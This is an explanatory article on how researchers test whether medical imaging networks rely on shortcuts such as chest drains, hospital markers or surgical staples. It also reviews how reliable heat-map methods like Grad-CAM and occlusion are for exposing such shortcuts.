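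The team compared the two groups by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a gap that was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87. Performance was worse for the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because a pneumothorax with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated one can be fatal.

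The gap doesn't prove that the network used the drain, because doctors may insert drains mainly when a lung has collapsed badly, and a large collapse is easier to see. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures found 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones, a gap that didn't come from signs of treatment.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert, another public collection. Two data-science students with no experience of medical images labelled the drains. Each test set had 300 X-rays with pneumothorax and 300 without, and the sets differed only in the share of pneumothoraces with a drain. The table gives the AUC for networks trained on 24,000 images.

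| Pneumothoraces in the test set | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On CheXpert, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows only from 0.10 to 0.08. The result holds across two collections and two sets of labellers, but the same objection about severity applies.

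Neither study reports separate scores for X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, and in the second study none of the 300 X-rays without pneumothorax had a drain. Such images exist, because a drain can stay in place after the lung has expanded again. Scores on them would answer the objection, since a high score on a healthy lung with a drain can't be due to a severe collapse. These images are also the closest match to the radiologist's remark about staples, which concerned scans that showed staples but no haemorrhage. The drain studies mainly show the opposite error, in which a network misses a pneumothorax because there is no drain. If a haemorrhage detector relied on staples in the same way, it would also do worse on bleeds in patients who had never had an operation.

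Comparing subgroups also requires a record of the feature. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises the usual practice of sorting images by database categories, because performance can drop for reasons that aren't in any clinical record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the information developers have. For example, a hospital database may include an operation but not whether the staples were still in the scalp on the day of the scan.

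### Changing the hospital or the machine

If nobody has recorded the feature, researchers can test the network in a place where the feature and the disease may no longer be correlated. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai (34.2 per cent of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2 per cent) or in Indiana (1.0 per cent).

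A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure was misleading because most of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of the others from the NIH, which made the mixed test set easier. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A separate network identified which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly from the metal markers that staff place in the corner to show left and right.

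Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
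| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The stronger the link between hospital and pneumonia, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. This is much stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the researchers set that link themselves. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals of the five results overlap.

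Results from simply testing a model at another hospital are harder to interpret, because the patients and scanners change and the labels may too. At Mount Sinai, for example, the labelling program counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so a lower AUC elsewhere is not necessarily due to a shortcut.

A shortcut can also keep working at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may perform well at other hospitals while relying on a medical practice common to all of them. According to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that networks for COVID-19 had learned the position in which patients were X-rayed, and concluded that testing on outside data wasn't enough to ensure reliability. Many hospitals use scalp staples, and recent surgery and bleeding probably occur together in most of them, so a detector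 that relied on staples might pass a test at a new hospital.

Even two machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, in which short laser pulses heat tissue slightly and sensors record the resulting sound. They had calf images from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries, taken on two machines. After they corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and differences in depth, a network could still identify perfectly which machine had produced an image (AUC 1.0). When it was given only a patch three millimetres square, its AUC was 0.98.

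Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect the artery disease, using 96 people each time and varying how strongly the machine was linked to the diagnosis. They measured the link with the phi coefficient. For a two-by-two table with counts a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

A value of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means that the diagnosis can be known from the machine alone. When the value was 0.5, 36 of the 48 people scanned on one machine were healthy, compared with 12 of the 48 on the other. The next table gives the AUC of four of the networks, each tested on three mixtures of patients.

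| Strength of the link in training | Tested with a link of 0.5 in the same direction | Tested with no link | Tested with a link of 0.5 in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The network in the bottom row recognised only the machine. The third row is more worrying in practice, because a developer who trained that network and tested it on patients from the same source would measure 0.82 and prefer it to the unbiased network, which scored 0.76 on the same patients. The error appears only when the link weakens or reverses. But the samples were small, and many of the individual figures are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction.

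In the Sydney sample, signs of surgery and bleeding had a phi coefficient of 0.26, almost the same as the link in the second row. The effect on a haemorrhage detector would probably be smaller, because a fresh bleed is often conspicuous, whereas the artery disease was hard for these networks to detect and the machine was trivially easy to recognise. Bender and colleagues also make the general point that the harm from a link depends on how difficult the real task is compared with the shortcut. They note that their two machines were different versions of the model, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

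Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that networks for photoacoustic images used another shortcut, the patient's sex. In the later study, the corrected images were still more strongly related to the machine than to sex, by one statistical measure of dependence.

### Hiding the diseased region

Researchers can also hide the part of the image where the disease should be. A network that still detects the disease must be using something else. *Mask of Truth*, which described how networks appeared to use pacemakers in chest X-rays, applied this test to five conditions, using 93,203 X-rays from the PadChest collection. The researchers trained some networks on whole images, some on images with the lungs blacked out, and some on the lungs alone.

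When they blacked out a rectangle containing the lungs, in both training and testing, the networks still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60. The networks must therefore have used information in the remaining strips of image beyond those three facts.

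This result shows that the strips contain usable information, but not that a network trained on whole images would use it. A second comparison gives better evidence on that point, because networks trained on whole X-rays did better on all five conditions when given only the surroundings of the lungs than when given only the lungs.

Signs of disease can extend beyond the lungs, so the researchers also showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions in images with the lungs hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are hidden. The networks evidently used features that the resident could not. However, the resident had presumably never practised on such images, while some of the networks had trained on thousands of them.

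The mask can itself become a shortcut. The same researchers hid parts of photographs of the back of the eye and trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc hidden, which suggested that most of the useful information was in the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in the pictures of one group and not the other, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0, evidently because it was responding to the size of the cut-out. The size of the disc isn't by itself a sign of glaucoma, so the original 0.78 may also have been partly due to a shortcut.

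On a head scan, the equivalent test would blank out everything inside the skull and leave the scalp and bone. If the software still gave stapled scans higher scores than others, it must be responding to the staples or to other traces of surgery outside the brain. If the difference disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the mask removes the streaks across the brain as well as any blood. The software might also give an empty skull an arbitrary score, because the input is unfamiliar.

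### Adding marks to an image

Adding a feature avoids some of these problems, since the diseased region stays in view. Winkler and colleagues (2019), for example, added ink markings to pictures of skin lesions. Doctors often circle a suspicious mole in ink before they photograph it, so ink and melanoma can occur together in the training images. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that the added markings could reverse a network's classification. The lesion was the same in both versions, so neither its severity nor the choice of patient can explain the change.

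Routine ultrasound scans in pregnancy provide a similar experiment. The operator freezes the picture, then adds text and calipers, the small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used 110 video recordings of this process to study a segmentation network, which outlines an organ instead of labelling the whole image.

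The outlines changed as the marks appeared, even though the picture underneath was frozen and a caliper doesn't reveal the exact border of a head. Lin and colleagues compared the outlines from before and after using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If the marks had had no effect, it would have been 100 per cent. The average was 95 per cent for the abdomen, 92 for the thigh bone, 89 for the head and 82 for the cervix.

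Another test shows that the marks had been helping the network. The team digitally erased them from the test images and compared the network's outlines with a doctor's. Agreement fell from 77 to 71 per cent for the head, from 76 to 72 per cent for the cervix, and by only two points for the thigh bone. Erasing a mark means inventing the pixels beneath it, which could have contributed to the drop, but the frozen videos don't have this weakness.

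Lin and colleagues found a different kind of shortcut in pictures of skin lesions, which photographers usually place in the middle of the frame. A network trained on these pictures hardly ever marked pixels near the edge as part of a lesion. When the researchers cropped the pictures so that lesions lay at the border, the network failed to outline them properly. Software that outlines suspected haemorrhages could in principle have similar faults, so an outline that matches a real bleed doesn't rule out the possibility that the software partly relied on a shortcut. However, Lin and colleagues expect shortcuts in segmentation to cause mainly missed regions, whereas the staple report describes a false positive.

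Ink and calipers are easy to draw. For features that are harder to imitate, researchers have begun using image generators to make counterfactual images, which show how the same patient's image might look with or without the feature. *Mask of Truth* describes two such methods. Weng and colleagues restrict the changes to an automatically chosen area. Pérez-García and colleagues specify the area to edit and the area to preserve, and describe the desired change in words.

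The generator may also alter something else. If it removed a drain and also made the lung look healthier, we couldn't tell whether removing the drain had lowered the score. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also question which medical features a general-purpose generator can reproduce.

Researchers must suspect a feature before they can add it in any of these ways. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists skin markings, drains and side markers among the known shortcuts in medical images, but notes that networks can also exploit cues that people don't see. Staples are visible, and the physics that produces their streaks is known, so a computer can simulate both without an image generator.

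### Streaks from too few X-ray views

Thalhammer, Schultheiß and colleagues (2023) added one kind of streak to head scans and measured the effect on a haemorrhage detector. Their paper, *Improving Automated Hemorrhage Detection in Sparse-view CT via U-Net-based Artifact Reduction*, is about CT in which the scanner takes readings from fewer directions. This exposes the patient to less radiation, but reconstructing an image from too few directions covers it in streaks.

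The team trained a detector on ordinary scans of 17,545 patients. For another 1,000 patients, they used the finished images to calculate what a scanner would have measured from 4,096 directions, then rebuilt each slice from all or some of these measurements. They also trained a second network to remove the streaks. The test set had 5,139 slices with a bleed and 34,286 without. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of slices without a bleed that the detector flagged.

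| Views | AUC with streaks | False positives with streaks | AUC after correction | False positives after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.974 | 6.7% | – | – |
| 1,024 | 0.962 | 9.8% | 0.974 | 6.1% |
| 512 | 0.931 | 19.2% | 0.973 | 7.0% |
| 256 | 0.857 | 27.4% | 0.967 | 7.4% |
| 128 | 0.756 | 34.8% | 0.942 | 9.6% |
| 64 | 0.708 | 37.8% | 0.884 | 18.3% |

At 256 views, false positives were four times as common as in the full images, and the share of missed bleeds rose from 9 to 19 per cent. The correction network brought false positives almost back to their original level and reduced missed bleeds to 11 per cent. An older smoothing method did less well, with an AUC of 0.913 at 256 views.

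This is good evidence that streaks alone can make a detector report blood that isn't there. Each slice served as its own comparison, so differences between patients can't explain the result. A learned correlation between streaks and bleeds can't explain it either, because the detector had trained on full-view images and the researchers added the same kind of streak to slices with and without a bleed. The streaks must have resembled blood, been unfamiliar to the detector, or both, but the experiment can't separate these possibilities. The increase in missed bleeds might suggest that the input was unfamiliar, but dark streaks can also hide real blood.

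The percentages don't show how a product would perform in a hospital, because Thalhammer and colleagues chose, for each number of views, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. A hospital's software has a fixed threshold and receives streaky and clean scans together, so its false positives could rise by more or by less. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so its decline shows that the detector became worse at ranking the slices.

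Streaks from metal also differ from those caused by taking too few views. Sparse-view streaks come from missing directions and form a fine pattern across the entire slice, with no single source. A staple causes faulty readings, which produce a limited number of streaks that point back to it, and some of these may not reach the brain. The detector also received only the brain window. Software that receives a bone window as well might recognise the staple and learn to discount the streaks around it.

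The correction's success may not carry over either. The correction network trained on pairs of images that were identical except for the streaks, which was possible because the researchers had made the streaks themselves. No such pair exists for a real patient with staples, who can't be scanned with and without them at the same moment.

### An experiment with simulated staples

A similar simulation could test the report about staples. It would start with head scans of patients who have never had brain surgery, some with a bleed and some without. A program would place a row of staples in the scalp and calculate how an X-ray beam of many energies passes through them, including scatter and noise. It would then reconstruct an image with staples and streaks from these readings. To show staples without streaks, the researchers would reconstruct the scan with no metal and then paint the staples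 in at 3071 HU, the top of the ordinary scale.

This gives four groups of images, showing staples alone or staples with streaks in scans with and without a bleed. Each image should be compared with the same scan reconstructed without metal, not with the hospital's original file, because reconstruction can slightly change the texture of the whole image.

If the software reveals its score, the best quantity to compare is the change in log-odds within each scan. With p₀ for the score before the staples and p₁ for the score after, it is

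Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

Raw scores can mislead because they cannot exceed 1. If the staples added 1.10 to the log-odds of every scan, a scan that scored 0.10 without them would score 0.25 with them, while one that scored 0.90 would score only 0.96. The staples would seem to matter less in scans with a bleed, although their effect on the log-odds was the same. The average Δ for staples alone measures the effect of the metal. Subtracting it from the average Δ for staples with streaks gives the effect of the streaks.

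Commercial software may show only whether it flagged a scan, in which case the researchers would count flags. The next table uses invented numbers to show the pattern that each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies. It assumes that, before anyone adds staples, the software flags 5 of 100 scans without a bleed and 95 of 100 scans with one.

| Explanation | No bleed, staples alone | No bleed, staples and streaks | Bleed, staples alone | Bleed, staples and streaks |
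|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike error | 5 | 30 | 95 | 95 |
| Correlation shortcut | 30 | 30 | 99 | 99 |
| Unfamiliar input | 15 | 25 | 85 | 75 |

The first two columns separate a look-alike error from a correlation shortcut. The scans with a bleed help identify unfamiliar input, because a shortcut should raise all scores. The bottom row shows only one of many possible patterns, since unfamiliar images can raise or lower scores. In the top row, bright streaks would raise some scores and dark streaks over the blood would lower others.

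Because each scan is compared with itself, the experiment wouldn't need many patients. Suppose researchers added staples and streaks to 200 scans without a bleed, and the model then flagged 20 scans it hadn't flagged before and stopped flagging two. If the additions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 8,000 experiments. The Sydney audit had only 25 post-operative scans without a bleed, too few for this precision.

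The images with staples alone are also flawed, because real staples always come with whatever streaks they cause, so a perfectly clean staple is unlike anything in a network's training data. A fifth group with streaks but no staples would help, as would scans with a simulated earring. If the earring raised the score as much as the staples did, the software would be reacting to metal in general rather than to a sign of surgery.

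Simulating staples on a scan of an intact head also omits the other traces of a craniotomy, such as cuts in the bone. If a detector responded to those traces and ignored the staples, the simulation would show no effect even though the detector did badly on real post-operative scans. Researchers could cover this case by digitally removing the staples and streaks from real post-operative scans, but they would have to guess what the tissue under the streaks looked like.

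Researchers could check whether the simulated streaks have the right brightness and length by scanning an artificial head with and without real staples attached. They would also have to count the scans that the software rejects, because a product that rejected stapled scans would produce neither false alarms nor correct flags on them. The program in the German audit rejected scans with severe metal artefacts.

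## Tests of whether heat maps reveal a shortcut

Simulating staples takes a lot of work. A heat map, an overlay meant to show which pixels most influenced a model's output, seems to be a quicker test. Whether colour on a staple means that the staple caused the flag depends on how the software makes the map.

### Two ways to make a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a popular method that works from inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and calculates how much the score y for a class, such as "bleed", would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. The average of these slopes over a feature map is that map's weight:

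αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, i and j give the row and column, and Z is the number of cells. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (an operation called ReLU):

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The software then stretches this small grid to the size of the image and colours it.

An invented network divides a head slice into four quarters, with a staple and its streak in the top left. It has two feature maps, each with one cell per quarter. The first responds to bright patches and the second to ordinary brain. The network averages each map over its four cells, multiplies the first average by 2 and the second by −1, and adds the results to get a score. Raising one cell of the first map by 1 raises the score by 2/4 = 0.5, and raising one cell of the second by 1 lowers it by 0.25. These slopes are the same in every cell, so the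 heat map weights the two feature maps by 0.5 and −0.25.

| Quarter | Bright patches | Ordinary brain | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

Both feature maps average 2, so the score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.88. The weighted sums also add up to 2. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that in networks that end with this kind of averaging, the cells always add up to the score, apart from a constant. The map shows where the evidence behind the score lies, but it isn't an independent check on the score.

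Occlusion maps are made using only a network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and watched how the output changed. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) describes a version of the procedure. The program records the score p for the whole image, covers one patch, runs the network again to get p′, and adds 1 − p′/p to every pixel under the patch. After covering every patch, it divides the map by its total.

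In the example, if a grey square over the top-left quarter removes the bright patch and adds nothing, the log-odds fall from 2 to −1 and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27. That quarter therefore gets 1 − 0.27/0.88 = 0.69 before the final division. The top right gets 0.07. The two lower quarters get slightly negative values because covering ordinary brain raises the predicted probability of a bleed.

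*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that an occlusion map requires no access to a network's structure or weights. A hospital could therefore make one for commercial software that displays a score. Occlusion is slower than Grad-CAM because the network has to run once for every patch. It also gives the network an unfamiliar input, a scan with a grey square in it. The two kinds of map don't agree closely. On 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion, although the other methods they tested correlated even less with occlusion.

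### What a hot spot on a staple can mean

The hottest quarter in the example contains both the staple and the streak. The error was a look-alike error because the first feature map responded to bright patches. If the feature map had responded to metal instead, because staples accompanied bleeds in the training data, the error would have been a correlation shortcut. The feature map could still hold exactly the same numbers, since the staple and the streak share a quarter, and Grad-CAM would then produce the same heat map.

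Real maps are finer, but not fine enough to remove the problem. The network that Chapagai and colleagues studied reduces an image of 320 by 320 pixels to a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Chilamkurthy and colleagues' haemorrhage detector takes slices of 224 by 224 pixels, which the same reduction would turn into a 7 by 7 grid. If the slice shows an area 22 cm across, each cell is about 3 cm wide. In the simplified head used earlier, the brain begins 15 mm below the surface, so one cell could contain the staple, the skull beneath it, the outer 15 mm of brain and a whole streak of typical length. The software smooths the grid when enlarging it, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

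Occlusion with small patches could in principle do better, by covering the staple and the streak in turn. But in a row of 30 staples, covering one leaves 29 in view, and the score may hardly move even if the network relies heavily on staples. The map would then be blank along the row. Someone who already suspects the staples can cover them all at once, but that is the masking experiment described earlier and no longer a general-purpose map.

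### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A heat map can expose a shortcut only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and comparing the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

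Grad-CAM and plain gradients (the slope of the score with respect to each pixel) passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers randomised many layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no training data.

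A staple and its streaks have some of the sharpest edges in a head slice. A heat map method that mostly traces edges would therefore mark them whatever the network had learned, and would seem to confirm a suspicion that the network relies on staples, which anyone looking at the scan might already have.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of these tests depends on the images and the task. On tasks designed to control for this, Guided Backprop passed as well as plain gradients did. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the weight test on eight methods using chest X-rays. Five failed on a network for pneumothorax, but only two failed on a network for pneumonia. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both. A pass or failure on photographs of birds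 therefore can't establish how a method will behave on head CT.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice on the same data and compared the two sets of heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For pneumothorax, the average SSIM ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the heat-map method. A hot spot on a staple could therefore disappear when a manufacturer retrains its software, even if the software's error rate stays the same.

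### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Most tests on medical images measure whether the heat map marks the disease. Arun and colleagues scored this from 0 to 1 by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map covers the radiologist's outline and little else. For pneumothorax, the best method scored 0.224, while a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404. They also tried using the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images as the map for every image. It scored 0.142, about as well as Grad-CAM and better than four of the other methods.

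Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. One measure was the hit rate, the share of images in which the hottest point lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was on average 29 per cent lower than that of radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. The gap was largest for findings that were small, complicated in shape or present in several places, and a row of staples has all three properties.

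One of the ten categories was "support devices", which covers hardware such as tubes and pacemakers. The networks recognised this hardware extremely well, with an AUC of 0.969, and since they were trained to report it, one would expect them to use it. Yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device in only 36 per cent of images. A map that does not highlight a staple is therefore poor evidence that the network did not use the staple.

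These figures depend on the network as well as the heat map method. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain, an accurate map should mark the drain and miss the lung, but this kind of test would count that as a failure. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the method causes the failures. To separate the two, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know.

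### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to rely on shortcuts. In one experiment, the network estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every training image from the pre-puberty group. They then added the tag to new images that the network had placed in other groups. If more than 85 per cent switched to "pre-puberty", they counted the network as reliant on the tag. To count as normal, a network had to switch on fewer than 10 per cent. The researchers used these altered images to confirm the shortcut, and then tested whether heat maps revealed it.

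The next table gives the average SSIM scores for four methods on the hand X-rays and on a similar task with knees. A perfect map marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Hand: three gradient methods | Hand: Guided Backprop | Knee: three gradient methods | Knee: Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged image: match with the perfect map | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.76 |
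| Normal network, tagged image: match with the perfect map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Untagged image: match between the two networks' maps | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.66 |

The top row shows that the maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, which is encouraging, but that they marked it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. With plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the score was 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that ignored it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted on one image could hardly tell which network had produced the map. A staple is a similar case because it is also conspicuous and the viewer already suspects it of being a shortcut.

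The bottom row is about a user who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this situation. The low scores for three of the methods show that the two networks' maps differed, but so did the maps of identically trained networks in the study by Arun and colleagues, and a difference alone gives the user no reason to look for a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But it too compares networks trained with and without the false signal, and a hospital that has bought one program has no version trained without that signal to compare it with.

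The researchers also added a blur to the background of some images. The methods did poorly at showing that a model relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew where it was.

Two hundred people judged whether a network that classified dog breeds was fit for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible false signals. Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty networks conclusively. Among those warned, people who saw heat maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, which did not differ significantly from the ratings of people who saw only the predictions. The only group that rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2, used a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names in advance. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, but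 they weren't radiologists, who might do better with medical scans.

### Comparing maps across networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, OSCAR, which compares three networks instead of relying on a viewer's impression of single maps. The first is the network being audited. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is balanced, and the third learns to recognise the attribute.

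In one test, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. The audited network trained on 4,975 X-rays of women with fluid and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of each of the other two combinations. For every test image, OSCAR makes a heat map from each network, divides it into blocks and ranks the blocks by heat. The median ranks over all the images give one ranking per network. OSCAR then predicts the audited network's ranking and the sex network's ranking from the balanced network's, using a straight-line fit, and correlates what is left over:

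ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex).

A high value means that the audited network and the sex network rely on the same blocks in a way that the balanced network doesn't. The blocks that contribute most to ρ form a map of the suspected shortcut.

On the chest X-rays, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the method of dividing the image. As the researchers raised the two rare combinations from 25 images each to 2,000, ρ fell towards zero. This is good evidence that ρ tracks the shortcut, because the researchers controlled the shortcut's strength. Checking whether a network had picked up the attribute would have been much less informative, because a simple program could recover the patient's sex from the internal features of one type of network almost as well after balanced training (AUC 0.909) as after skewed training (AUC 0.924).

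The evidence that OSCAR finds the right place is weaker. The researchers turned down the blocks OSCAR marked and turned up those linked to the task. For a network that identified hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the group it served worst rose from 21 to 75 per cent. For the same type of network on chest X-rays, it rose only from 26 to 30 per cent, and for another type of network it fell slightly. Achara and colleagues suggest that fluid doesn't always collect in the same place, so no fixed set of blocks fits every patient.

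A median over thousands of scans could also hide staples, since their position depends on where the surgeon cut. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, instead keep a separate map for each image and group images with similar maps. They found several patterns within single collections, and these had different error rates and were not represented by one average map. Both versions still require the auditor to name the attribute. An audit for staples would also need access to the detector's internal workings, enough scans with a record of surgery to train two more networks, and some way to align the patients' heads across scans.

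### Maps on wrong flags

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a map can warn that a particular flag is wrong, which is closer to what a radiologist wants to know. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions for each network. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were false. For each flag, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest:

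E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies).

If networks tend to rely on the wrong part of the image when they make errors, false flags should have a lower E than correct ones. The table compares how well E and the convolutional network's confidence separated correct flags from false ones, measured by AUC.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
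| Concentration of heat in the chest (E) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Distance of the score from the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

At the two American sites, E was no better than guessing. In Hanoi it carried some information, but less than confidence did. Keeping the more confident half of the flags there reduced the share of false flags from 57 to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it to 50 per cent. The researchers also set up a warning system at the NIH that combined E with measures of confidence. When they applied it elsewhere, adding E never improved the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the system worse.

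Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false flag comes from strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag. The same should hold for the head, because a streak across the brain would put the heat inside the skull, as a real bleed would.

But E is a crude measure, because a chest drain lies partly within the chest and a network that relied on drains could still score well. A radiologist looking at the same map might notice the drain at once, but the study had no human readers.

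### How radiologists use the maps

In practice, radiologists often use heat maps for the simpler task of working out what triggered a flag. The American hospital network that found 243 of 632 flags to be false gives its radiologists a small desktop widget that lets them see the flagged images without opening the full scan. According to Carey, the widget and the heat maps showed reviewers that unusually dense areas could trigger a flag. Mungovan and colleagues suggest that radiologists who know the common causes of false flags can use the widget to sort cases more effectively. This is plausible, but they give no reading times. The reviewer in Kundisch and colleagues' German audit also used coloured maps to assign causes to false positives.

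*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* does report a measured benefit. Three radiologists read 912 lung CT images, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. On the second reading, their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent and they read about a quarter faster. They had already seen every image once, so memory could explain part of the gain. The maps were also unusually accurate, with the hottest point on the tumour in 91 per cent of cases.

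A radiologist can dismiss a false flag without knowing why the network raised it. If the heat map highlights a staple and a streak, and the radiologist finds no blood there or anywhere else in the scan, the flag is wrong. Even a coarse map can save time by showing the radiologist where to look.

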